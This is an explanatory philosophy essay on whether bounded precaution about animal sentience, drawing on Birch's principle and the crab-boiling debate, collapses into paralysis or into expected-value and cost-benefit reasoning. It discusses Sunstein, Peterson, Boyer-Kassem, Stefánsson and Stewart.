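# Is limited precaution about sentience either paralysing or just cost-benefit analysis?

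## What is bounded precaution about sentience, and what is the dilemma?

Bounded precaution about sentience is the view that people should protect a creature that might be able to suffer, even without proof, as long as there is enough evidence to take the possibility seriously and the protection is proportionate. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who developed it for animals whose sentience scientists still dispute.

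For example, cooks and processors often drop crabs alive into boiling water, and a government could require them to stun the animals first with an electric current. *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021), which drew on more than 300 studies, recommended something close to this. It called for a ban on boiling alive wherever "a more humane slaughter method is available", unless effective electrical stunning comes first (quoted by the news site Refractor). The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 then recognised decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, prawns and their relatives) as sentient beings in UK law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law*, 2026). The UK's environment department, Defra, later promised guidance "clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method" in its *Animal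 welfare strategy for England* (2025), as quoted by the shellfish trade body SAGB (2026). In New York City, two council members have introduced a bill that would stop restaurants boiling crustaceans alive but still let them serve crab, according to Species Unite's campaign page *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*.

Nobody knows for certain whether a crab feels anything when it is boiled, but there is some good evidence that crabs can feel. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, singles out experiments by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel on hermit crabs, which live in borrowed shells. The crabs traded off the quality of a shell against the strength of the electric shock they received inside it, which suggests that they were weighing something unpleasant against something they wanted. The evidence from morphine is weaker. Experiments from around 1990 seemed to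 show that it dulls pain in crabs, but in 2011 Barr and Elwood could not reproduce the effect in another species. They suggested that the drug had only left the earlier crabs temporarily unable to move.

A government can go wrong in two ways. It can allow live boiling when crabs do feel pain. This is under-attribution, which means treating a sentient being as if it were not sentient. Or it can require stunning when crabs feel nothing. This is over-attribution, and it makes processors buy equipment and customers pay more without benefiting anyone. Many people think under-attribution is the worse mistake. But that view needs an argument, and Żuradzki, in a 2026 commentary on Birch's later book *The Edge of Sentience*, asks for a justification more sensitive to the domain.

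### Harm, evidence, remedy

Precautionary principles developed in environmental and health policy in response to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and got it too late. Their wordings vary a great deal, but according to an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, they all have the same three parts: a type of harm, a level of evidence that some activity causes it, and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell (2004) take this analysis as their starting point in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), calls the three parts together a "tripod" and any particular way of filling them in a "version" of the principle.

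A precautionary principle for crabs could take many forms. The harm could be any discomfort, or severe pain in very large numbers of animals. The evidence could be a bare possibility, one sound experiment, or something near proof. The remedy could be a research grant, a rule on stunning, or an end to the crab trade. Precautionary principles in this sense include both "if crabs might conceivably feel discomfort, close the fishery" and "if several experiments indicate severe pain, fund a study of stunning", and hardly anyone would accept both.

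Writers usually divide versions of the precautionary principle into weak and strong. A weak version rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The standard example is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This requires so little that, as Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions at all still complies, as long as they never give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

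A strong principle demands action. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, leans this way because it calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. The principle that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises is stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that it requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic cost is high. The most extreme version, which can be called strong precaution without qualification, forbids any option that carries a possibility of serious harm, no matter what is lost by forbidding it.

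### Birch's principle of 2017

Birch's Animal Sentience Precautionary Principle (ASPP) adapts the Rio wording to animals. Under the ASPP, where there are threats of "serious, negative animal welfare outcomes", uncertainty about whether the animals are sentient is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent those outcomes. On its own, this principle is weak. Birch strengthens it by following the philosopher Stephen John and reading it as two rules, one about evidence and one about action. The evidence rule sets a deliberately low bar for accepting that there is a threat. Under the action rule, policymakers should act in good time once the evidence clears that bar.

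The evidence rule, BAR, applies to whole orders of animals. An order is a broad biological grouping, such as the decapods, which include around 15,000 species. Under BAR, there is enough evidence of sentience in an order to justify legal protection once experiments of normal scientific quality have found statistically significant evidence of one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. Under the action rule, ACT, lawmakers should aim to bring all animals in orders that meet BAR within the scope of animal protection law.

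In *Refining the precautionary framework*, a reply to the first round of commentators, Birch (2017) explains that a credible indicator must show the animal combining information about an injury with information about its other needs or its surroundings, so that it can respond flexibly. The hermit crabs' trade-off qualifies, but merely having nerve endings that respond to damage does not. The experiments must still be rigorous. The leniency comes afterwards, in inferring sentience from one indicator and in extending that conclusion from one species to its order.

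The same reply amended both rules:

- BAR gained a clause on evolutionary inference. If two orders meet the bar, and normal methods of reconstructing family trees then make sentience likely in a third, the third counts as well.
- ACT gained a clause on content. Once an order is in, any law bearing on its treatment should include cost-effective measures for its welfare, whether the law concerns food, research, conservation or recreation.
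- ACT also gained a clause on thin evidence. Where people dispute whether an order meets the bar, or where it shows one indicator but not two, lawmakers may commission urgent research and look again soon. If nothing significant turns up either way, the presumption favours protection.

The last change is a real concession. One indicator was enough for immediate protection in the original version, but it may lead only to a research programme and a deadline in the amended one.

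Three things keep this from becoming strong precaution. The first is BAR, since Birch rejects a default presumption that every animal is sentient, partly because it would cover the nematodes and fruit flies on which much biomedical research depends. The second is the word "serious", although it excludes less than one might expect, because Birch counts the number of animals affected and fisheries catch roughly one to three trillion wild fish a year. The third is that ACT settles only which animals the law covers, not what the law should require. On Birch's reading of the evidence, crabs meet BAR and so belong in animal protection law, but whether that law should make processors stun them depends on whether stunning is cost-effective.

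How far precaution is limited therefore depends largely on "cost-effective", which can mean quite different things. Birch uses it to compare means. Once the evidence is sufficient, policymakers should ask which feasible measure prevents the harm at the lowest cost, not whether preventing it is worth it given their other goals. Birch writes bluntly in the reply, "act now, regardless of your concerns about paperwork or food prices". On this reading, a very expensive measure can count as cost-effective if nothing cheaper would prevent the harm.

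Others limit how much precautions may cost. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the principle as people now apply it to artificial systems. On its description, the principle has a probability threshold for sentience and mandates only relatively low-cost policies. Birch's phrase sets no such limit on cost.

Scholars also disagree about whether cost-effectiveness can be kept separate from general cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that it can, because one can look for the least costly means to an end without asking whether the end is worth the cost. Turner and Hartzell, who call "cost-effective" a "fudge word", find it hard to see how anyone could identify the most cost-effective precaution without first analysing risks, costs and benefits.

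### Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an option *a* can lead to outcomes with values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

EV(*a*) = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

and the corresponding decision rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

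For the crabs, let *p* be the probability that a crab suffers when someone boils it unstunned, *H* the badness of that suffering, and *C* the cost of stunning one crab, with *H* and *C* in the same units. Suppose for simplicity that stunning always works. Boiling without stunning then has an expected value of −*pH*, and stunning first has a value of −*C* whether or not crabs are sentient. Stunning has the higher expected value when *pH* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*H*. If the suffering would be fifty times as bad as the cost, stunning is better at any probability above 2%.

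Expected-value reasoning can thus be very cautious. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2017) would change flights if a bomb report had only a 0.1% chance of being right, because losing one's life is more than a thousand times worse than the inconvenience. Ng would still fly at the ordinary risk of about 0.00001%. On this approach, the evidence needed to trigger a precaution depends on the stakes and on how burdensome the precaution is, whereas BAR does not change with either.

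Cost-benefit analysis is one specific way of applying expected value. It puts all the costs and benefits on a single scale, usually money. In the standard form that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, analysts estimate what people would pay for a benefit or accept as compensation for a loss, multiply these amounts by their probabilities, and add up the results. Expected value requires only that the values be comparable, wherever they come from.

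The difference is large for animals. A crab has no willingness to pay, so a standard cost-benefit analysis counts its pain only to the extent that people would pay to prevent it. If nobody cares about crabs, the analysis assigns the pain no value. Ng's calculation is in terms of welfare, so it includes the crab's own suffering directly. Someone could therefore think that cost-benefit analysis is a terrible way to decide how to treat crabs and still think that expected value is the right way.

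### The dilemma

Government documents can make caring about animals and counting costs look like a single activity. Defra affirms a collective moral duty to protect the animals that people control, and in the very next sentence undertakes to consider the effects on the economy, businesses and the cost of living. The dilemma arises from asking how much the duty still contributes once the costs have had their say:

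1. A precautionary principle about sentience either forbids options because of a possible serious harm, whatever the cost of forbidding them, or lets the costs and side-risks of a precaution affect what it forbids.
2. In the decisions that matter, every option carries some possibility of serious harm, and so does doing nothing.
3. So a principle that ignores the cost of forbidding ends up forbidding every option, and a rule that forbids every option cannot guide anyone.
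4. A principle that counts costs and side-risks needs some way to compare them with the risk to the animals.
5. The only defensible way to compare them is by expected value.
6. A principle that compares them by expected value gives the same verdicts as expected value, and so is not a distinct decision rule.
7. Therefore a precautionary principle about sentience either cannot guide decisions, or is not a distinct decision rule, or compares risks and costs in an indefensible way.

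Replacing "expected value" with "cost-benefit analysis" in steps 5 and 6 makes the argument more ambitious, because a defender would then have to show that the comparison must use both probabilities and a single scale of costs and benefits.

A defender of bounded precaution will question these premises. Premise 1 may leave out Birch's own rule, which takes the goal of preventing the harm as fixed and uses costs only to choose between means. Premise 2 treats any possibility of harm as enough, but an evidence bar is meant to screen some possibilities out. Premise 5, that nothing else will do, is the most demanding. Premise 6 concerns decision rules, so it does not apply to someone who thinks of precaution as a duty of care, or as a procedure for public deliberation like the one in which Birch later placed four tests of proportionality, the PARC tests.

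The argument derives from an older one about environmental policy. Steel reports a common charge that the precautionary principle is either vacuous or irrational, and calls it the dilemma objection. On a weak reading, the principle is only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, which critics call true but trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. On a strong reading, they call it incoherent because regulations also carry risks, so the principle rules out the steps it recommends. The sentience dilemma keeps the objection to strong readings, but it treats weak ones as redundant rather than vacuous, since they do give guidance but expected value reasoning already provides it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists vacuity and redundancy as separate objections, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

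The seven steps combine arguments that different people make for different purposes. Sunstein argues that strong precautionary principles paralyse decision-making, but in the context of health, safety and the environment. For animals, the redundancy charge draws on Ng, who supports precaution and objects only to Birch's remark that anyone who insists on always weighing expected costs against expected benefits will reject the precautionary principle. Ng sees no conflict, because the principle, properly used, is in Ng's view a less precise version of maximising expected welfare. Ng offers this as a justification for the principle, and it becomes an objection only for someone who wanted precaution to add something further.

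### Contradiction, paralysis and excess

The half of the dilemma that concerns strong principles often bundles together three complaints, and they are worth pulling apart.

One is that the principle contradicts itself. Klein (2017), in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, gives an example with crustaceans, which Birch quotes in the reply. Decapods may be sentient, so the precautionary principle says to avoid using them in research. But research on decapods might help to cure cancer and spare people untold harm, so the same principle says "full steam ahead". Here one rule both forbids and demands a single course of action. (Klein finds Birch's extension of the principle plausible, and agrees with Steel that a suitable test of proportionality deals with this sort of problem.)

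A rule is paralysing if it forbids every available option, including doing nothing. A rule can do this without contradicting itself, though Sunstein's argument, as the encyclopedia reports it, moves directly from contradictory recommendations to paralysis. For example, a rule against doing anything that might lead to severe suffering would forbid boiling crabs alive. It would also forbid requiring processors to stun their crabs, if they might respond by sending them to a country with crueller methods, and it would forbid closing the fishery, if that might leave fishing families destitute. These prohibitions are consistent with each other, but together they rule out every option. A contradiction appears only if one adds that some option must always be permissible.

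The remaining complaint is that the principle demands too much, which Turner and Hartzell call "precautionary excess". A rule can be consistent and leave an option open, but still be unreasonable because it sets no upper limit on the precautions people must take. After the stunner there could be a second stunner in case the first fails, then dimmer holding tanks, then an inspector on every boat. One can nearly always imagine another measure that would make the harm a little less likely. An evidence bar doesn't solve this, because crabs have already cleared it by the time the question comes up. A limit on cost would help, but Turner and Hartzell think it can come only from the economic thinking that the precautionary principle was meant to avoid.

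## Why is strong precaution said to be incoherent?

Critics who call strong precaution incoherent usually make one of two arguments. Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a rule against every possible serious harm forbids every option, because every option might cause such harm. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in a 2006 paper in *Risk Analysis* that even a rule that only ranks options by their chance of catastrophe conflicts with other conditions on rational choice. A defender can avoid Sunstein's argument by changing the rule, but Peterson's argument may then apply to the new rule.

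### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects to strong precaution, which demands regulation of any possible risk, but not to weak precaution. As Sunstein defines the strong version, a risk must have some scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks a risk deserves regulation just because someone is worried about it. But this threshold is very low, and once a risk meets it, there is something like a presumption in favour of strict controls.

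*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* calls this version hypothetical, and many defenders of precaution would disown it. But Sunstein finds it in real documents, such as the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead unless people fully understand the potential adverse effects.

The argument has five steps:

1. The rule forbids any option that carries a plausible possibility of serious harm.
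2. Leaving an activity alone carries such a possibility, which is why someone wanted to regulate it.
3. Regulating the activity strictly carries such a possibility too.
4. So does any milder regulation, which leaves some of the old risk in place and creates some of the new one.
5. So the rule forbids leaving the activity alone, regulating it strictly, and everything in between.

Only step 3 needs support, and Sunstein gives three reasons for it. First, regulation can deprive people of benefits. Long testing, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from those who need them. Second, regulation can push people towards substitutes that have their own risks, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Third, regulation costs money, which matters because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

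Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how far the argument from cost can go. The limit was 50 parts per billion, which in the worst case might have cost more than 100 lives a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending it takes to cause one death, through lower incomes, run from $7 million to $50 million. At the low end, $200 million could cost about 30 lives. So the stricter limit might kill more people than it saves, and the laxer limit might kill a hundred. (The US Environmental Protection Agency had another worry, that higher bills would drive people to private wells with even more arsenic in them.)

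Sunstein says only that reasonable people believe spending of this kind can cause deaths, and he does not endorse any of these estimates. But a rule that requires so little evidence of harm has to count that possibility as a risk. A defender who dismisses the income effect as too speculative has to explain why equally uncertain evidence about low doses of arsenic should count.

The argument is weaker when applied to animals. Sunstein's rule covers health, safety and the environment, so almost any cost can lead to a harm it covers. A rule that covers only severe animal suffering is less likely to forbid every option. If a stunning requirement makes crab more expensive, the customer's loss is not animal suffering, so it does not trigger the rule. A critic would have to show that the requirement could itself cause severe animal suffering. For example, production might move to a country with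 crueller methods, or diners might switch from crab to shrimp, which are much smaller, so that more animals die for each meal. Such effects are common but not universal, and where there are none, the rule leaves at least one option open.

However, a rule this narrow ignores harm to people, and few defenders of animals want that. Sunstein raises a similar problem for people who defend precaution as a way to correct the neglect of environmental values. Sometimes those values are on both sides of a decision, as with nuclear power. When they are on only one side, the interests on the other side may also be neglected, such as those of poor people who would benefit from genetically modified crops.

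### Why the rule seems to give guidance

If the strong rule forbids everything, nobody can follow it, yet many people think they do. Sunstein attributes this to their applying the rule to some risks and overlooking others, and he argues that several well-known habits of thought determine which risks they overlook.

Loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something much more than one likes gaining the same thing, makes the harm from a new activity seem larger than the benefits people would forgo by banning it. Many people also believe that nature is basically benign, so intervening looks more dangerous to them than leaving things alone. People worry about risks that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook those that don't, such as heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October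 2002, for instance, some people took precautions that involved extra driving and so probably increased their risk.

Finally, people overlook the side effects of the precaution itself. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this "system neglect", identifies it as the most frequent mistake, and urges regulators to consider a wider range of effects.

This explains why people fail to notice the paralysis, but the five steps have to establish that the rule is paralysing. For animals, the same habits may work against precaution. People already enjoy cheap crab, so loss aversion makes a new welfare rule look expensive. Suffering also comes to mind more easily when the animal has an expressive face, which a crab does not. Sunstein accepts that a precautionary principle can do some practical good by drawing officials' attention to risks they would otherwise ignore, and crabs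 seem a better candidate for this than most environmental risks. But officials would still need a rule for deciding what to do about those risks.

### The two "mights" in Klein's example

Klein's example of decapods in medical research has the same structure as Sunstein's argument, except that one risk falls on decapods and the other on humans. The rule "if doing something might lead to serious harm, do not do it" forbids the experiments, because decapods might be sentient. If refraining counts as doing something, the rule also forbids refraining, because the experiments might have helped to cure cancer.

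The word "might" covers two different doubts here. A researcher who cuts into a crab certainly injures it, but the crab may not feel anything. Cancer patients do suffer, and the doubt in their case is whether research on crabs will ever help them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of decapod sentience is 30% and that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a cure. If "might" means any probability above zero, both risks trigger the rule, and it forbids both experimenting and refraining. If "might" means at least 1%, only the risk to the crabs triggers the rule, and it forbids only the experiment. If "might" means at least 50%, neither risk triggers it. The contradiction comes from setting the threshold for "might" so low that both risks trigger the rule.

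A higher bar does not always remove the contradiction. If the choice concerns a whole research programme with a 5% chance of producing a major treatment, both risks exceed the 1% bar and the contradiction returns. For the single experiment, the 1% bar removes the contradiction only by ignoring the chance of a cure, even if the cure would save millions of people.

The example also depends on treating a failure to prevent harm like causing it. The Wingspread statement is about an "activity" that raises threats of harm. The experiment is an activity, but refraining from it is not, so on this wording there is no clash. Sunstein would probably suspect that loss aversion is behind this distinction. Someone who thinks that people have a stricter duty not to inflict suffering than to relieve it will see a moral difference, and Klein's example doesn't settle who is right.

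### Peterson's proof

Both arguments work against rules that judge each option separately and forbid the risky ones. One repair is to compare the options and choose the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe. If the options can be ranked this way, at least one ranks lowest, so the rule never forbids everything. Peterson's argument applies to comparative rules like this one.

In Peterson's framework, a decision-maker chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. The decision-maker has no numerical probabilities, only rankings such as "more likely than". An outcome is called "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution, such as many deaths or severe pain in many animals.

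Peterson proves two theorems, each about a different wording of the rule. In the simpler wording, one act is better than another if it is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and the two are equally good if they are equally likely to lead to one. Stewart (2024) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that this version conflicts with a single further condition, which Peterson calls covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

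Here is a version of Stewart's proof using two methods of slaughtering crabs. The first has a 9% chance of causing severe pain to a thousand animals and a 1% chance of causing it to a million. The second has a 1% chance of causing severe pain to a thousand and a 9% chance of causing it to a million. Both have a 10% chance of a catastrophe, so the rule ranks them as equally good. But the first method is obviously better, and covariance requires the rule to rank it higher. As Stewart recognises, a defender can easily fix this by dropping the clause about equal likelihood. The theorem defeats only rules that treat all catastrophes as equally bad.

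Peterson's other theorem is more serious. It concerns a much more modest rule, together with three conditions on rational choice. Symbols adapted from Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) make the rule and conditions easier to compare. X ≺ Y means that Y is better than X, X ∼ Y that they are equally good, and X ≼ Y that Y is at least as good as X. L(X, *p*) is how likely act X makes the fatal outcome *p*.

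- *Precaution*: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the other is better, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. In symbols, if L(Y, *p*) is sufficiently greater than L(X, *p*), and neither is negligible, then Y ≺ X.
- *Archimedes*: if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better non-fatal outcome, some non-negligible drop in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. In symbols, if X′ is X with some likelihood moved from *a* to a worse outcome *b*, then there is an X″, which is X′ with a lower likelihood of *p*, such that X″ ∼ X.
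- *Dominance*: if one act has an outcome at least as good as another's in every state of the world, the other is not better. In symbols, if Y(*s*) ≼ X(*s*) for every state *s*, then it is not the case that X ≺ Y.
- *Total order*: the decision-maker can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. In symbols, X ≼ Y or Y ≼ X, and if X ≼ Y and Y ≼ Z, then X ≼ Z.

Archimedes is the least familiar of these. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, illustrates it with illness. If a fever becomes more likely and a headache less likely, things are slightly worse, but some small reduction in the risk of death would make up for it. Peterson grants that nobody may be able to work out such a trade in practice, but thinks this doesn't invalidate the ideal.

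The four conditions are jointly inconsistent. Peterson regards the other three as fundamental to rationality, and so gives up Precaution.

To see where the conflict lies, suppose a government is choosing between two policies for prawn farming. The fatal outcome is severe suffering for a vast number of prawns. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Policy | Good harvest | Poor harvest | Catastrophe |
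|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Y | 30% | 63% | 7% |

Policy Y makes both a good harvest and a catastrophe less likely than policy X does. According to Archimedes, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly balances the lower chance of a good harvest. Suppose a reduction from 10% to 7% does this, so that X ∼ Y. If three percentage points is a sufficient difference, Precaution requires that X ≺ Y. But Y cannot be both exactly as good as X and better than X.

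The defender will reply that three points is not a sufficient difference. Stefánsson has a proof that blocks this reply. It replaces Archimedes with a weaker condition, *Weak Archimedes*: some increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can be *at least* made up for by a better chance of good non-fatal outcomes. Suppose five points make a sufficient difference, and there are four policies, each allowing more farming than the last.

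| Policy | Good harvest | Poor harvest | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| C | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| D | 80% | 13% | 7% |

Each step raises the chance of catastrophe by only two percentage points. Suppose that the much better harvests make up for this each time. Then A ≼ B, B ≼ C and C ≼ D, so by transitivity A ≼ D. But catastrophe is six percentage points more likely under D than under A, so Precaution requires that D ≺ A, which contradicts A ≼ D.

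Stefánsson's proof requires that the chance of catastrophe can rise far enough for the steps to add up to a sufficient difference. Stefánsson thinks defenders of precaution have to accept this, because otherwise nothing would ever trigger their rule. The proof does not use Dominance or require the decision-maker to be able to compare every pair of acts.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but raises three objections to his premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Peterson replied in the same issue of the journal that each objection can be answered (*Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, 2017), and Boyer-Kassem then responded.

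One objection is that applying Peterson's conditions requires a list of possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when nobody has a complete list. When companies began using chlorofluorocarbons, for example, nobody was weighing the damage these chemicals would do to the ozone layer. According to Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Peterson answers that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that one could in principle rank the outcomes. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods, but not for how good or bad the outcomes are.

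This objection doesn't help a rule about sentience very much. We already know the important possibilities for crabs, which are that they feel pain in boiling water or that they don't. The difficulty is deciding how likely each one is.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Precaution, as Peterson words it, is a poor account of what cautious people believe, because it considers only the *most likely* fatal outcome of each act. Suppose that a nuclear plant is leaking and there are two ways of repairing it. One kills the repair team in a single scenario, which has a 15% chance of happening. The other kills them in five different scenarios, each with a chance of about 8%. Peterson's rule compares 15% with 8% and favours the method with five deadly scenarios, although its total chance of killing the team is about 40%. (The percentages are invented, but the structure is Boyer-Kassem's.)

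Peterson replies that it is better to merge the matching scenarios into one, and that standard decision theory also sometimes gives different advice when the same case is described differently. Boyer-Kassem answers that Peterson has not explained why merging them is better, and that the example still works if the scenarios differ a little.

Stefánsson handles this more convincingly than Peterson. Decision theorists normally merge scenarios with identical outcomes, which deals with the leak. For the harder cases, Stefánsson applies Precaution only to decisions in which each option has a single fatal outcome. This is enough for the proof, because any general principle that implies Precaution in these simple cases is false if Precaution is false there.

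The restriction matters for sentience, though. Klein's example involves two different catastrophes, one for the decapods and one for cancer patients. Precaution can be used to compare only catastrophes that are equally bad, so it can't guide a decision in Klein's case until someone decides how the suffering of crabs compares with that of people.

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to Archimedes, which is not a standard principle of decision theory and which Peterson introduced for this proof. It is also what a believer in precaution denies. Peterson described the intuition behind precaution as the thought that people should avoid some outcomes even when the potential benefit of risking them is "enormous", but Archimedes allows benefits to make up for such risks. The conflict is therefore unsurprising, and someone who believes in precaution can reject Archimedes without being inconsistent.

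Peterson largely concedes this. In a passage that Boyer-Kassem quotes, Peterson writes that the key intuition behind Archimedes "is at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. Whether to accept Archimedes is then a question about values, which rationality alone cannot settle.

Part of this objection is that Archimedes assumes people can always compare the value of lives, money and ecosystems. Peterson suggested that one could construct a similar theorem for outcomes that can't be compared. Boyer-Kassem doubted this, but Stewart has since constructed one. Stewart's version requires judgements only about which acts are acceptable choices, not about which acts are better than others. It replaces Archimedes with the assumption that, for at least one pair of acts, choosing the one with the sufficiently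 greater chance of catastrophe is acceptable. This assumption is still inconsistent with Precaution.

So appealing to incomparable values doesn't avoid the problem. But the stronger theorem also makes Boyer-Kassem's diagnosis look right. If a rule never allows anyone to choose the sufficiently more dangerous act, it trivially doesn't allow that choice in a particular case. The mathematics therefore adds very little, and the disagreement is about whether any such choice is ever acceptable.

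### Which conditions must a rule about sentience accept?

Defenders of animals therefore need to decide whether benefits can ever outweigh a very small increase in the chance of the worst outcome.

Suppose a power cable to a hospital must cross a seabed where crabs live, and laying it slightly raises the chance of severe suffering for many of them. If no benefit can justify that increase, the hospital cannot have its cable, whatever its patients would lose. People do not treat risks to human beings this way. Ng is willing to fly at the ordinary level of risk, and almost everyone accepts some extra danger on the road to get to work. It would be strange to allow such trades when human lives are at stake but never when crabs might suffer.

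Stefánsson has little hope of persuading anyone who rejects all such trades, and finds the position too implausible to deserve serious discussion. This dismissal is a little hasty, since Boyer-Kassem is right that the position is consistent. But most defenders of precaution don't hold it. Steel reports that they often dismiss absolutist readings of the principle as unfair distortions. Anyone who asks for *proportionate* protection also already accepts that some risks are worth taking.

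Allowing benefits to outweigh only negligible increases in risk doesn't avoid the contradiction, because small increases add up. A hundred increases of 0.05 percentage points make five points, and if each one is acceptable, the same contradiction follows by transitivity. That leaves a defender of strong precaution with three possible concessions.

The defender could give up transitivity. Then a government might approve each expansion of prawn farming in turn, from policy A to policy D, find that it prefers A to D, and pay to undo all of them. It would then have the same reasons to start again. This is a version of the money pump, the usual argument for keeping transitivity.

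Alternatively, the defender could replace "sufficient difference" with a fixed threshold. Any chance of catastrophe below the threshold is tolerable, and other things being equal, an option above it is worse than an option that isn't. Stefánsson shows that a threshold rule can be transitive, but its verdict can depend on whether risks are assessed separately or together. Suppose the threshold is 5% and ten prawn farms apply for licences, each with an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe. Each farm would be acceptable on its own, but all ten together would not be, because their combined chance of a catastrophe is nearly 10%. A regulator who wanted to avoid this would have to decide in advance about every farm that might ever apply. Stefánsson allows that this may not be strictly inconsistent, but it would make the rule very awkward to use.

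An evidence bar for sentience has a similar problem. Imagine twenty orders of animals, each of which narrowly misses the bar, and suppose that each has a 10% probability of being sentient, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them is sentient is about 88%. A government that judges each order separately protects none of them, although it is very likely that some of the unprotected animals can suffer. (The possibilities are not really independent, since a discovery about one order often bears on others, but the problem does not disappear unless they are very closely linked.)

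The remaining concession is to let a large enough benefit outweigh *any* increase in risk, with larger increases needing larger benefits. This removes both contradictions, but Stefánsson doubts that such a rule would still be faithful to the precautionary principle, because it would come too close to ordinary expected-utility reasoning. Stefánsson thus raises both halves of the dilemma, although about environmental catastrophes rather than sentience.

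Stewart is more hopeful, and suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. Suppose experts cannot agree on a single probability that crabs suffer, and say only that it is between 5% and 40%. If the suffering has a badness of 100 and stunning costs 10, then boiling without stunning has an expected value between −5 and −40, and stunning has a value of −10. Stewart first removes any option that is not best at any probability in that range. Both options remain, since boiling without stunning is best at 5% and stunning is best at 40%. Stewart then chooses the remaining option with the better worst case, which is stunning.

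If stunning cost 50, it would not be best on any of the probabilities, and the rule would remove it at the start. So costs can defeat a precaution under this rule, but when the evidence leaves the matter open, caution decides. (Stewart notes that Paul Bartha and colleagues have proposed the opposite order, in which avoiding catastrophe comes first.)

### Is bounded precaution among the rules that fall?

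Sunstein's argument defeats strong precaution whenever every option carries a plausible risk of the type of harm the rule covers. That is nearly always the case if the rule covers serious harm to any human or animal. The theorems also apply to rules that never forbid every option. They show that no transitive ranking of policies can rule out all sufficiently large increases in the chance of catastrophe while letting benefits outweigh small increases at every level of risk. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, argues that the charge of incoherence is no reason to abandon the precautionary principle altogether, and neither Sunstein's argument nor the theorems show otherwise.

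As worded, Birch's ASPP avoids both objections, because it only rules out using uncertainty about sentience as an excuse for delay. It neither forbids an option merely because the option might cause harm nor ranks options by their chance of catastrophe.

The incoherence objection doesn't defeat BAR either, because BAR is a rule about what to accept as sufficient evidence, and Peterson explicitly allows rules of this kind. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time, and all six became critically ill. Peterson thinks it would have been reasonable to believe that the drug was dangerous until there was good evidence that it was safe, and that this belief might have led the researchers to dose the volunteers one by one. Peterson argues that, in assessing risks, wrongly believing that something is dangerous is usually a less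 serious mistake than wrongly believing that it is safe. Birch gives much the same reason for setting a low bar for sentience.

ACT is harder to place because it is about what to do. Lawmakers can always extend the law to another order of animals, so that part of the rule does not paralyse anyone. The difficulty is in the cost-effective measures that the law must then contain. If lawmakers must adopt the cheapest measure that prevents serious suffering, however expensive, then no benefit to people can justify leaving the risk in place. Most defenders of precaution reject that absolutism, and such a duty could conflict with a similar duty to cancer patients in the way Klein describes. If lawmakers may instead reject a measure because it costs too much for the risk it removes, neither problem arises, but they need a way to decide when the cost is too high.

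## Do an evidence bar and a proportionality test prevent paralysis?

An evidence bar does not prevent paralysis by itself, because risks on both sides can meet it, as the decapod research programme example showed. Steel raises the same objection to any fixed standard of evidence. A high bar makes such cases rarer, but the bar for sentience is deliberately low.

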